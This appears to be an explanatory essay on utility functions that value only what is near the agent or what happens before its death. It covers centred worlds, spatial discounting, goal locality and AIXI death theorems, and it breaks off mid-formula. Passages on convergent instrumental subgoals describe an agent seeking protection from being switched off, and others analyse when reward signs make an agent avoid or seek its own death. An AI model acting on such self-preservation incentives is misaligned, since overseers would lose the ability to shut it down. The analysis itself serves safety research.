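# Utility functions that value only what is near the agent or happens before its death

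## What does it mean for a utility function to refer to the agent itself?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Many utility functions score an outcome by its contents alone, such as how many people are healthy or how much forest is standing. A self-locating utility function scores an outcome partly by where, when or who the agent is in it. An agent with such a function may value only what happens near it, only what happens before it dies, or only those possible histories in which it exists.

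Suppose Ann has money for one project and will die in thirty years whichever she picks. A sea wall abroad will give people 1,000 extra years of healthy life, all after her death. Famine relief abroad will give 400, all within the next decade. A clinic on her street will give 200, of which 50 fall within her lifetime.

| Project | All healthy years | Within a kilometre of Ann | Before Ann dies |
|---|---|---|---|
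| Sea wall abroad | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Famine relief abroad | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Clinic on her street | 200 | 200 | 50 |

If Ann wants the most good, she builds the sea wall. If she wants the most good within a kilometre of her, she opens the clinic, and if she wants the most good before she dies, she pays for famine relief. She can accept every figure in the table under all three rules, because they differ only in which column she uses to choose.

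When results are uncertain, Ann multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. That sum is the option's expected utility:

EU = Σ p(o) · u(o)

If famine relief has a one-in-two chance of delivering its 400 years and otherwise delivers nothing, its expected utility is 200.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *b*, which is called a positive affine transformation, leaves the order of the options the same. Each option's expected utility becomes *a* · EU + *b*, because the probabilities sum to one. Other transformations can alter choices. Ann prefers 200 years for certain to an even chance of 300, but squaring her utilities makes the comparison 40,000 against 45,000, so she takes the gamble. Adding a constant to only some outcomes can also alter choices. For example,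 adding a bonus to every outcome in which Ann is alive in 2050 amounts to giving her a new preference.

Rescaling one part of a mixed utility function also changes the agent's preferences. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a betting problem in which one kind of selfish agent expects exactly half the utility that an altruist expects, so the two make the same choices. In an agent that has both kinds of preferences, the factor of two matters because the altruistic part has more influence on its choices.

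### Worlds and centred worlds

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be, including everything that happens anywhere and at any time. The first column of Ann's table depends only on the world, while the other two also depend on which person in that world is the agent. Two papers from 1979 argue that this further fact is more than a formality, though it looks like one as long as Ann knows that she is Ann.

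Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The sentence "John Perry is making a mess" does not explain why he stopped, unless one adds "and I am John Perry", which brings the pronoun back. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, meaning that their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry's other cases concern time and place. A professor knows all morning that his meeting starts at noon, but at noon he sits still in his office until he realises that it starts *now*. Two lost campers can agree about every sentence in their guidebook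 and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, because even a complete description of the world leaves that open.

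One could object that there may be a second world, alike in every quality, in which the gods have traded places, and that each god merely doesn't know which of the two worlds he is in. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and supposes the god knows he is not in it. The god still cannot tell which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

Desires behave in the same way. Lewis borrows Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac who is lost in a library and wants to find his way out. Suppose a world contains two such amnesiacs, only one of whom gets out, and Lingens cannot tell which he would be. He wants that world if he would be the one who escapes but not if he would be the other, so a single number for the whole world cannot capture his desire.

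The remedy is to attach the numbers to centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, compares it to a map with a "you are here" arrow. Lewis took the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked what a cat wants when a dog chases it. Some worlds contain one such cat safe on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws, so the cat can't simply want or fear those worlds. It wants to be at the centre marked on the roof. The centre includes a time because a person can know his whole life story and still not know what time it is. Lewis's example is an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all night and wonders whether it is 3:49 yet.

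Very little else in decision theory has to change. The agent now has a probability and a utility for each triple of a world *w*, an individual *i* and a time *t*, and expected utility becomes

EU = Σ p(w, i, t) · u(w, i, t)

In Lewis's example, Lingens knows that he is one of two amnesiacs, one in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and one in the Widener library, where it is up. Each man can go down or up, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight possibilities. If both men go down, only the Stanford man gets out, so the same world is good for Lingens if he is the Stanford man and bad if he is the Widener man. If escape scores 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of going down equals the probability that Lingens is the man at Stanford, which doesn't exist if only whole worlds have probabilities. A utility function without self-location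 is the special case in which *u* gives the same number whichever inhabitant and time are marked.

Not everyone accepts that indexicals have this special role. Perry's example convinced many philosophers that some beliefs cannot be described in other terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*. But Millikan (1990), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, argues that an agent does not in general need to take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent to act, and that the relations it does need to take account of are usually of another sort. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some in the sense he intended. This dispute seems to matter little for the design of utility functions. A function that ignores everything after a death has to specify whose death, and centred worlds are a convenient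 way to keep track of that even if they reveal nothing deep about belief. Chen similarly says that a reader who doubts that the probabilities are distinctively self-locating can call them "agent-linked" without affecting the argument.

### "Everything to me" and "everything to Ann"

Armstrong applies the distinction to preferences. Two nationalists in different countries may both live by "my country right or wrong" but want different things. If each names the country instead of saying "my country", their stated preferences also differ.

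Suppose that two copies of Ann, with the same memories, reasoning and evidence, wake up in Room 1 and Room 2, and that a machine will deliver a single chocolate bar to one of the rooms. Both copies have the preference "everything to me". Evaluated at the copy in Room 1, their utility function assigns 1 to delivery to Room 1 and 0 to delivery to Room 2. Evaluated at the copy in Room 2, it assigns the reverse. The copies share a utility function but disagree about which world is better. If both instead have the preference "everything to the woman in Room 1", they agree, and the copy in Room 2 tries to get the chocolate delivered to Room 1.

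If neither copy knows her room, the pronoun version gives her an even chance of the bar under either delivery and so a tie between them. (What such copies should pay for a bet is a harder matter, and it depends on how much each of them values the other.)

Perry's account of belief helps explain why both phrasings are useful. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state and will look into his own cart, even though each shopper's belief is about a different person. Similarly, "everything to me" describes the internal state that the two copies share, and it lets us predict that each will reach for the bar. But we have to name a room to describe the outcome each copy is trying to bring about.

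Self-locating preferences are different from selfish ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory I*, defines a selfish agent as one whose preferences concern only its own welfare ("Give me that chocolate bar") and a selfless agent as one that cares about the state of the world but not about anyone's welfare ("Save the rainforests"). He counts patriots as arguably selfless, but a patriot whose motto is "my country" has a self-locating preference. Conversely, a guardian who wants everything to go to Ann cares about a single person, but this preference does not depend on the guardian's own place in the world.

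The pronouns also differ in whether the thing they refer to changes. Ann is the same person every day of her life, but "here" changes when she walks and "now" changes whatever she does. A fixed limit on value is defined by a particular place, date or named individual, such as "within a kilometre of 12 Mill Lane" or "before 1 January 2060", and doesn't change when the agent moves or ages. A moving limit is defined by "here" or "now", so it travels with the agent. Under "the next ten years", a benefit that arrives in 2045 counts for nothing in 2030 but in full in 2036.

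We can test whether a limit moves with time by holding the world w and the individual i constant in u(w, i, t), varying the time *t*, and seeing whether the utility changes. "Before I die" behaves like a fixed limit within one life, even though it contains "I", because it picks out the same death on every day of Ann's life. It picks out a different death only when i changes to another person.

Some ordinary wants require a utility function whose reference point moves with the agent through time. Lewis describes looking forward to the end of graduate admissions, after which he will sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He knows all along what date admissions will end, but he wants to be located after that date, and a function that refers only to dates cannot represent that want.

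### Agent-relative value in ethics

Moral philosophers make a related distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* classifies a reason as agent-relative if the condition under which a person *p* has it mentions *p*. For example, "If it will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote it" describes an agent-relative reason because the condition mentions p. Ethical egoism yields agent-relative reasons, while objective utilitarianism yields agent-neutral ones.

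A case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, discussed in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, shows why one ranking of worlds can fail to express a rule of this kind. Hans, Franz and Jens must each choose whether to kill in order to prevent the other two from killing. Suppose that nobody should kill and that everybody should bring about the best outcome. For Hans to refrain, it must be better that Jens and Franz kill than that Hans alone does. For Jens to refrain, it must be better that Hans and Franz kill than that Jens alone does. Fewer killings are also better than more. Put together, these give a circle:

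Hans alone > Hans and Franz > Jens alone > Jens and Franz > Hans alone

The usual repair gives each man his own ranking, a "better relative to Hans" and a "better relative to Jens", which differs from what is better *for* Hans because that concerns only his welfare. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* instead defends keeping a single ranking and changing what is ranked, so that "I kill", thought of in the first person, ranks below any outcome in which two other people kill. The two repairs are mathematically similar, since a separate function uᵢ(w) for each person and one function u(w, i) over centred worlds can assign the same numbers. Philosophers disagree about which of them still ranks outcomes by goodness. That question doesn't arise for a utility function, which represents what an agent prefers, not what it ought to prefer.

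### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In English, "me" refers to whoever is speaking. Someone who designs an agent has to specify what "me" refers to in another way. *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by Wei Dai on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists three ways to do this.

The designer can compute utility from the agent's own perceptions, as in a robot that maximises the reading on its own battery gauge. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that predicts its future inputs and acts to maximise the reward they contain. The robot needs no description of itself, because its gauge is connected only to its own battery. However, such an agent values a false reading as much as a true one, and gives no value to events that never reach its sensors. One commenter on the post objects that he cares about the ducks in a pond near his childhood home, not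 his perception of them. If he cared only about the perception, he says, he would simply drug himself.

A designer can instead write a fixed, detailed description of the agent into a utility function over worlds. For example, the machine with serial number 4471 could have the goal "keep the machine with serial number 4471 running". This corresponds to "everything to Ann". Dai associates this design with updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Dai thinks humans cannot come to be selfish this way, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. A commenter answers that a pointer would be enough. A file offset, the number that gives a position in a computer's storage, leads to different data on different computers, but it still leads to the same data when someone moves the computer to another room. This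 is very nearly "everything to me", because what the offset refers to depends on which computer it is in.

Dai's remaining design starts with a utility function that values everyone. After each observation, the agent changes the function to exclude anyone who has not made the same observation. For example, an agent might start by valuing a hundred people equally, see a red wall, and stop valuing the sixty who saw a blue one. Dai argues that both this agent and the perception-based one would have grounds to rewrite themselves if they could. The exclusions also need not leave only one individual. If the agent has a copy whose observations always match its own, it never stops valuing that copy.

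## How can value be confined to what is near the agent?

Ann's second rule counts healthy years within a kilometre of her and ignores the rest. It is one case of a general recipe. Divide the world into places, give each place a number for how good things are there, and multiply that number by a weight that depends on how far the place is from the agent. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the products:

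U = Σ w(d(x)) · v(x)

Here v(x) is the value at place x, d(x) is the distance from the agent to x, and *w* turns distances into weights. Ann's rule sets *w* to 1 up to a kilometre and to 0 beyond it. If *w* is 1 everywhere, distance has no effect and the agent wants the most good.

### Weight functions

Most of the evidence about which weights people use comes from research on spatial discounting. Seth Baum, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on it, defines spatial discounting as comparing gains and losses at different places, just as ordinary discounting compares them at different times. Sargisson and Schöner (2020), in *Hyperbolic Discounting with Environmental Outcomes across Time, Space, and Probability*, compare four formulas that psychologists and economists had already used for delays. Under the exponential weight, e^(−kd), each extra kilometre removes the same fraction of the remaining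 weight. The hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + kd), drops quickly at first and then levels off. The other two, called hyperboloids, add an exponent *s*. One applies it to the whole denominator, and the other, due to Rachlin, applies it only to the distance, giving 1/(1 + k·d^s).

In the table, *k* is 0.1, with distances in kilometres, and *s* is one half. For comparison, the table includes a sharp radius and a function that gives everything beyond the neighbourhood the same reduced weight.

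| Weight function | 1 km | 20 km | 100 km | 5,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp radius of 10 km | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Rachlin's hyperboloid | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Full weight within 10 km, half beyond | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the sea wall is 5,000 km from Ann. Under Rachlin's hyperboloid, its 1,000 healthy years are worth about 124 to her, so she still opens the clinic on her street, which provides 200 healthy years that she counts at nearly full weight. Under the weighting in the last row, the sea wall is worth 500, so she builds it.

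If the weight falls off gradually with distance, the number of distant places also matters. On flat ground, the area of a ring one kilometre wide grows in proportion to its distance from the agent. If value is spread evenly, the exponential weight in the table shrinks fast enough to compensate, and 99 per cent of the total weight lies within about 66 km. The hyperbolic weight shrinks too slowly. Of all the weight within 1,000 km, 92 per cent lies more than 100 km away, and on an endless plane the total would be infinite. An agent with the hyperbolic function cares little about any one distant village but a great deal about all of them together.

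Sargisson and Schöner asked 224 first-year psychology students to rate their concern about an air pollution scenario at distances from 5 to 5,000 km, and to say how much time they would devote to dealing with it. Rachlin's hyperboloid fitted both sets of answers best. Time fell more steeply with distance than concern did, so the weight students gave to each distance depended on the question. The scenarios were hypothetical, and it is hard to know which answers are closer to the students' utility functions.

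People giving away real money seem to follow a simpler rule. In *Four essays on the role of distance for economic decision-making*, Ziemann (2023) describes laboratory experiments he ran in Germany with Lisa Bruttel. Participants divided donations between two places where a charity did the same work, such as protecting owls or researching cancer. When one place was in their immediate vicinity and the other was 250 km farther away, they favoured the near one, even if this reduced the total donation. When the places were about 250 and 500 km away, they favoured neither. Ziemann concludes that a single extra weight for the immediate vicinity is enough, as in the last row of the table.

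The results fit a reduced weight beyond the neighbourhood better than a sharp radius beyond which nothing counts, although indifference between two distant places would be consistent with either. In the experiment where favouring a place cost the charity money, the charity received more when neither place was nearby. Someone who gave both places zero weight would have had no reason to prefer the larger total.

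Data do not always show whether value stops at a cut-off distance or declines gradually. Welling, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantity matter for distance decay?*, surveyed residents of two German cities about paying for new trees and green space. One of their models gives no value to greenery beyond a certain distance from a person's home, with that distance chosen to fit the answers best. They compared this and related cut-off models with the more usual ones, in which value changes gradually with distance. The models fitted about equally well, but the cut-off models gave a total benefit to residents roughly half as large. Welling and colleagues could not tell which total was more accurate, and they note that economic theory does not specify the correct form. Yamaguchi and Shah, in *Spatial discounting of ecosystem services*, also find ample evidence that value declines with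 distance but few foundations for this in welfare economics.

A cut-off does have one practical advantage for things that are scattered about. To apply a gradual weight, Welling and colleagues had to pretend that all the new trees stood at the centre of the planting area. A cut-off lets the analyst count the trees inside the circle. (Because the circle is drawn around the home, it is a fixed limit for as long as the person doesn't move house.)

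Some apparent distance weights only reflect how effects spread. Perrings and Hannon (2001), in *An Introduction to Spatial Discounting*, argue that a positive spatial discount rate may be justified because the environmental effects of economic activity diffuse, much as growth in the capital stock justifies discounting over time. If smoke thins out as it drifts, a factory harms a distant town less than a near one, even for someone who cares about both equally. That difference belongs in v(x), and a designer who also includes it in *w* counts it twice.

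The favoured region can also have an irregular shape. In *Space-Time Discounting in Climate Change Adaptation*, Baum and Easterling (2010) discuss the Commonwealth, a group of 53 nations with ties to the former British Empire, which favours its members' welfare when it helps countries adapt to climate change. The favoured region follows the members' borders, so a country's distance from a centre would be a poor predictor of whether the Commonwealth favours it.

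### Measuring how local a goal is

In the 2020 forum post *Locality of goals*, Adam Shimi proposes comparing goals by how far they extend from the system that has them. He defines a goal's locality as inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything needed to evaluate the goal. The goal "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as possible, because the ball only has to contain the sensor. Keeping the room at 23 °C needs a ball about the size of the room, and preventing every death from cancer needs one that contains the whole world.

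Shimi follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in doubting that a simple thermostat's goal is about the room. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. Its goal is therefore a sensor reading, and a false reading would satisfy that goal just as well, as with the robot and its battery gauge.

If the model of the world includes time, the ball extends into the past and future too. A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second has a more local goal than one that wants to twitch as much as possible forever.

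For a utility function with a sharp radius, Shimi's ball is the region inside the radius. The measure is less useful when value falls off gradually. An exponential weight never reaches zero, so the ball has to contain everything, and by this measure the function is no more local than a wish to end cancer everywhere. A designer could instead use the ball that contains 99 per cent of the weight, but would then have to justify choosing 99 per cent.

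A commenter on the post also objects that the size of the ball needed to check a goal depends on what happens in the world. If someone moved the room to the other side of the continent, or cut it into four pieces and sent each to a separate galaxy, the smallest ball would be enormous. If the measure allows for such cases, almost every goal about the environment has a locality of zero, and the measure does little more than separate those goals from goals about the system's own inputs, outputs and internal state.

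The agent may also be spread out. If part of its memory is across the galaxy, the ball around the agent must be huge to cover even a goal about its own memory. If we instead measure distance from the agent's nearest part, the agent can make any goal local by putting a piece of itself beside whatever the goal concerns.

The commenter also complains that the measure confuses displacement with size. An agent that cares about a single vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as one that cares about the entire galaxy. Shimi mentions an alternative definition in which the ball can be centred anywhere, and the measure is its radius plus the distance from its centre to the system. He expects this to give similar numbers, and in ordinary space it gives exactly the same ones. No point in a ball is farther from the system than this sum, so the sum is never less than the radius of the smallest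 ball centred on the system, and it equals that radius when the system is the centre. The alternative therefore doesn't help with the vase. The commenter suggests covering the relevant places with balls of some minimum size and adding up the radii, which would make the vase count as small wherever it is.

A fixed limit answers the objections about moved rooms and scattered agents if it is defined by a region rather than an object. Suppose Ann wants warmth in the space her kitchen now occupies. If someone moves the kitchen, the limit stays where it was, regardless of where Ann is or whether her parts are scattered. A limit defined as "Ann's kitchen" would move with the kitchen. A fixed limit must also specify the region's location and size, so it distinguishes the vase from the galaxy.

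It does not help Ann find out what is happening in the region. The commenter notes that nobody can be certain of having eaten an ice cream, since a magician might have deceived them, so any distance "needed to check" depends on how confident one must be. He also doubts that a system can have goals about its environment, because it can test only its inputs, outputs and internal state. This doubt seems to go too far, since Ann can prefer that the clinic cure people, and act on that preference, without seeing the patients' records.

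### Improving a place or moving to a better one

The difference between fixed and moving limits matters most when the agent can travel. Suppose the agent's surroundings are worth 3, and it has time either to improve them to 5 or to travel to a distant place that is already worth 8. Both limits are sharp, and neither includes both places at once.

| Option | Home | Distant place | Whole world | Fixed limit at home | Moving limit |
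|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Improve home | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Relocate | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

With the fixed limit, the agent improves its home, and the world's value rises from 11 to 13. With the moving limit, it relocates, which raises its utility from 3 to 8 but leaves the world no better than before. It would still relocate if the journey used up materials from its home and left the place worth 1, because the damage would be outside its limit once it left. The world's value would then fall to 9.

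This result depends on "here" meaning wherever the agent is when the value arises. If "here" instead means where the agent is when it decides, the agent has no reason to relocate and improves its home. But if something later carried it to the distant place, its preferences would change.

A gradual fall-off weakens the incentive to move. If the distant place has weight *w*, improving home is worth 5 + 8w and relocating is worth 8 + 3w, so the agent moves only if *w* is below 0.6. If that place is 20 km away, an agent with the hyperbolic weight in the earlier table (0.33) leaves, while one with Rachlin's hyperboloid (0.69) stays and improves its home. In general, the agent relocates if (1 − w) times the initial difference in value between the two places exceeds the improvement it could make at home.

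When an agent moves towards one reward, its distance to every other available opportunity also changes. *Some theoretical notes on spatial discounting* (2019) lists this among the factors that distinguish spatial choices from choices about delay. Waiting for a reward does not usually bring some rewards closer and push others away. With a moving limit, these changes in distance alter the value of the whole surrounding world, so the agent has a reason to seek out places with many good neighbours. Baum and Easterling describe something similar in climate migration, where people in one region come to prefer another as the climate changes the value of different regions.

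If the utility function counts everything near any part of the agent, the agent can also raise its score by spreading itself out. It can put one part in the distant region, leave the rest at home, and score 3 + 8 = 11 without improving anything. A designer could average over the parts instead, but then the agent might gain by getting rid of the part in the worse place.

A fixed limit also has a loophole. If the 8 units at the distant place are transportable goods, the agent can bring them home. Home is then worth 11 and the distant place nothing, so the world still totals 11. The agent improves the world only when that is a better use of its effort than collecting what already exists elsewhere.

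### Why local values do not keep actions local

An agent that values only a small region still has reasons to act outside it. Suppose Ann's utility function gives weight only to her street, and a dam 200 km upstream may fail and flood it. If repairing the dam would prevent an expected loss of 50 healthy years on the street, and spending the same money locally would save 20, she pays for the repairs, even though she gives no weight to how they affect the valley below the dam.

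Something far from the agent may still matter to it as a means if it can affect the region before the agent stops caring about that region. No influence travels faster than light, so for an agent that cares about a radius *r* for a period *T*, the possible causes lie within a distance r + cT of the agent, where *c* is the speed of light. For a room and a single second, that distance is already about 300,000 km. Physics therefore sets no useful boundary on what such an agent might want to control. The practical boundary depends on the resources control would take and on how strongly distant events affect the region.

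Shimi warns that a system whose goal lies in its environment may pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that serve many different final goals. A machine whose goal is to keep one room at 23 °C for a century has a use for spare generators, control of the power grid and protection from anyone who might switch it off. Shrinking the room doesn't remove these uses, since even a single sensor that must read 23 for a century needs a power supply and someone to maintain the building around it.

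The agent also has a narrower interest in distant things than someone who values them. John Wentworth's work on abstraction, which a comment under the post appears to draw on, treats distant variables as interacting only through a summary of each other.

The valley matters to Ann only through the water that flows from it to her street. If two plans release the same amount of water but one drowns the valley's inhabitants, her utility function gives her no reason to prefer the plan that spares them.

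Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent values a distant place as an end or as a means. Ann's neighbour, who loves the valley for its own sake, might pay for the same repairs as Ann. If an engineer diverted the river away from the street, Ann would stop paying but her neighbour would not.

Even a preference about something distant can be rewritten as a function of local things. Suppose an agent cares about the state *x* of a lake that it never sees, and knows about it only through a gauge. For each gauge reading *o* and action *a*, let

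u′(o, a) = Σ p(x | o, a) · u(x)

This new function depends only on the reading and the action, but an agent that maximises its expected value makes the same choices as before. The concern for the lake is now implicit in the probabilities. If an agent with different beliefs about how gauges relate to lakes is given u′, it may ignore the lake. How local a utility function looks is therefore a poor guide to how far the agent's actions will reach.

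### What "near me at this moment" means in relativity

Ann's limit covers what is within a kilometre of her *now*, so it tacitly assumes a single answer to which distant events happen at the same time as her decision. According to special relativity, two observers in relative motion give different answers, and neither is mistaken.

Two observers with relative speed *v*, moving along the line to an event at distance *d*, disagree about when it happens by roughly v·d/c². At walking pace and a distance of one kilometre, the difference is far less than a trillionth of a second. For the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, it is four or five days. Measured distances also depend on the observer. If Ann measures a tower as one kilometre from her door, a traveller flying along the line between them at 80 per cent of the speed of light measures 600 metres. A limit of 800 metres would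 therefore exclude the tower in Ann's frame of reference but include it in the traveller's.

Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, raises a related problem for moral theories that add up value across the universe, since how remote an event is in time is also relative. All observers agree on the spacetime interval between two events, and *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* uses it to put the contents of an infinite universe in an order that doesn't depend on anyone's speed. But the interval is a poor measure of nearness. For events separated by a time t and a distance d, its square is c²t² − d², which is zero whenever a ray of light can connect them. If a flash of light leaves Ann's window today and reaches a star four light-years away, the interval between its departure and its arrival is zero, so a limit based on small intervals would include the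 star.

Another option is to measure time along the agent's own path. *Moral relativity*, a forum post about discounting the welfare of future people, points to proper time, the time recorded by a clock that travels between two events. All observers agree on what Ann's watch reads when she opens the clinic and when she dies, so "the next ten years on my own watch" is a well-defined limit on events that happen to her. This limit does not by itself determine which events elsewhere are near her, because those events are not on her path.

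A designer can define nearness using the frame in which the agent is momentarily at rest. At each reading of her watch, Ann counts what is within a kilometre of her in that frame. Observers moving relative to her can work out the same list, so the limit does not depend on who describes it. Two agents with the same utility function may still have different lists if they pass each other at speed, but a self-locating function allows for this because it can assign different numbers to different centres.

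The rule can fail when the agent accelerates. Each change in velocity tilts the set of events that count as simultaneous, and successive sets cross at a distance of c²/a, where *a* is the acceleration. Beyond that distance, one event can count as "now" at more than one reading of the agent's watch, so a function that adds up nearby value from moment to moment can count the event twice. At Earth's gravitational acceleration, the sets cross nearly a light-year away. Bringing the crossing within Ann's one-kilometre radius would take about nine trillion times that acceleration.

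Radar gives a different definition of an event's distance and time. The agent sends a light signal and notes when the echo returns from the event. The distance is half the elapsed time multiplied by the speed of light, and the time of the event is the midpoint between sending and return on the agent's clock. This definition also uses only the agent's own path, and it gives a single time to each event that can return an echo. But it can disagree with the momentary rest frame when the agent accelerates, so the designer still has to choose between them.

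A fixed limit needs a frame of reference as well. "Within a kilometre of 12 Mill Lane" treats the ground as stationary, although the Earth moves around the sun at about 30 km a second. Specifying the Earth as the frame is enough for any limit of ordinary size. For a limit that moves with the agent, the agent itself is the frame, which works as long as it has one path. If its parts travel separately, their clocks and rest frames differ, and the designer has to specify which part is the centre.

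## What happens when value stops at the agent's death?

Ann's third rule counts the healthy years that people enjoy before she dies. Number the calendar years from now, let v_t be the value of what happens in year *t*, and let *T* be the last year of her life. The rule is then

U = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T

Stopping the sum at death in year *T* gives the same total as letting it run forever with every later term set to zero. The cut-off therefore gives the years after death a value of zero on the same scale as the years before. When Ann compares a longer life with a shorter one, she compares the value of the extra years with that zero.

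In the first table Ann lived another thirty years whichever project she chose, so it didn't matter where zero lay on the scale. Suppose instead that she can take a dangerous posting, which would give her ten years worth 5 each, or stay at home for thirty years worth 2 each. The posting is worth 50 and home is worth 60, so she stays. Now subtract 1 from the value of every year of her life. The posting is worth 40 and home is worth 30, so she goes. She still ranks one year against another as before, but each year now compares less well with being dead.

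The cut-off also gives Ann a reason to live longer even if doing so helps no one. If the people on her street would together enjoy ten healthy years in every calendar year whatever she did, each extra year of her life would add 10 to her utility but change nothing for them. If her rule also subtracted years of illness, and these outnumbered the healthy ones, she could raise her utility by dying early, although the illness would continue without her. Similarly, an agent with a moving limit can raise its utility by relocating.

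### AIXI and the missing percept

Several proofs about the cut-off concern AIXI, the ideal learning agent that Wei Dai used as his example of selfishness based on perception. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to maximise its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives simpler environments more probability at the start and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. No computer could run AIXI, which serves as a definition of ideal behaviour.

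Some of the programs AIXI considers produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. Nobody can filter them out, because no general method can identify them. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, which makes them what mathematicians call a semimeasure.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

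L = 1 − Σ p(e | history, action)

The sum covers every percept *e* that might come next. If the agent expects one percept with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3 and no others, its probability of dying at this step is the remaining 0.1. They call this death because an agent of this kind is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If the percept never comes, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. The definition is also flexible, since for every pattern of risk over time there is a semimeasure that matches it.

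A common objection to AIXI is that it treats itself as outside the world it acts on, so an approximation of it might drop an anvil on its own computer. In the comments on the forum post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, the post's author adds that an earlier discussion of AIXI's death had overlooked programs that stop producing percepts. Such programs let AIXI assign a probability to its own death without representing the computer it runs on.

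A designer can instead model death as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. The designer then has to choose a reward for that percept. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that the two models are equivalent if this reward is zero. For any environment with missing probability, there is a second environment that assigns this probability to the death percept. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the same value in both environments after any history that both allow, because the terms involving the death percept have zero reward and drop out of the second environment's value, leaving the same sum as in the first.

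AIXI behaves as if it would receive zero reward forever after its death, even though nobody specified that value. It can also take death into account without having a concept of it.

### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

Martin and colleagues first study AIμ, a version of the agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, to separate the effect of giving death a value of zero from the effects of learning. They suppose that one of its actions leads to certain and immediate death. That action has a value of exactly zero because no reward can follow it.

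Theorem 7 assumes that rewards are bounded (within fixed limits) and never negative, and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Because no reward is negative, that value must be positive. It is therefore higher than the zero value of dying, so AIμ avoids the fatal action. Without the assumption of a nonzero value, every action could have the same zero value as death.

Theorem 8 shows that if rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. A fatal action has a value of zero, while any action that leaves the agent alive for another step has a negative value. The proof requires strictly negative rewards because an agent that can collect a reward of zero forever is indifferent between doing so and dying.

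Neither theorem covers rewards of mixed sign. Suppose an agent that does not discount will receive a reward of 5 at the next step, −8 at the step after that, and 0 from then on. If its only chance to die is now, it takes it, because its future rewards add up to −3. If it can also die after the first reward, it collects the 5 and then dies.

The theorems also leave out slow and uncertain deaths. Imagine an agent that receives −0.1 at every step and discounts each step by a further 10 per cent. Its whole future is worth −1. If the only way to die begins with a reward of −10, the agent lives on in spite of its negative rewards. Conversely, an agent with positive rewards may take large risks. If its future is worth 10, it will accept an even chance of death in exchange for a future worth 25, since half of 25 is more than 10. (The same comparison determines what it would pay for safety.)

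Martin and colleagues describe the range of rewards as a parameter that controls the agent's drive to preserve itself. Death is worth 0, so no outcome is worse than death if rewards range from 0 to 1, and none is better if they range from −1 to 0. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and its designers would not have to list forbidden acts. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

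The cut-off makes that problem worse. A quiet off switch and an explosion that destroys the building would both kill the agent immediately and with certainty, so both have a value of zero, and nothing in the agent's utility function favours the switch.

### Why adding a constant changes the choice

Adding a constant to every utility normally does not change an agent's choices. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of AIXI* that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the same policies optimal if the environment is a proper measure, meaning that the probabilities of the next percept always sum to one. The agent then never stops receiving rewards, so every policy gains the same total from the added constant.

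If the agent can die, a policy gains only for the steps at which the agent is still alive. Adding *c* to every reward gives

new value = old value + c · D

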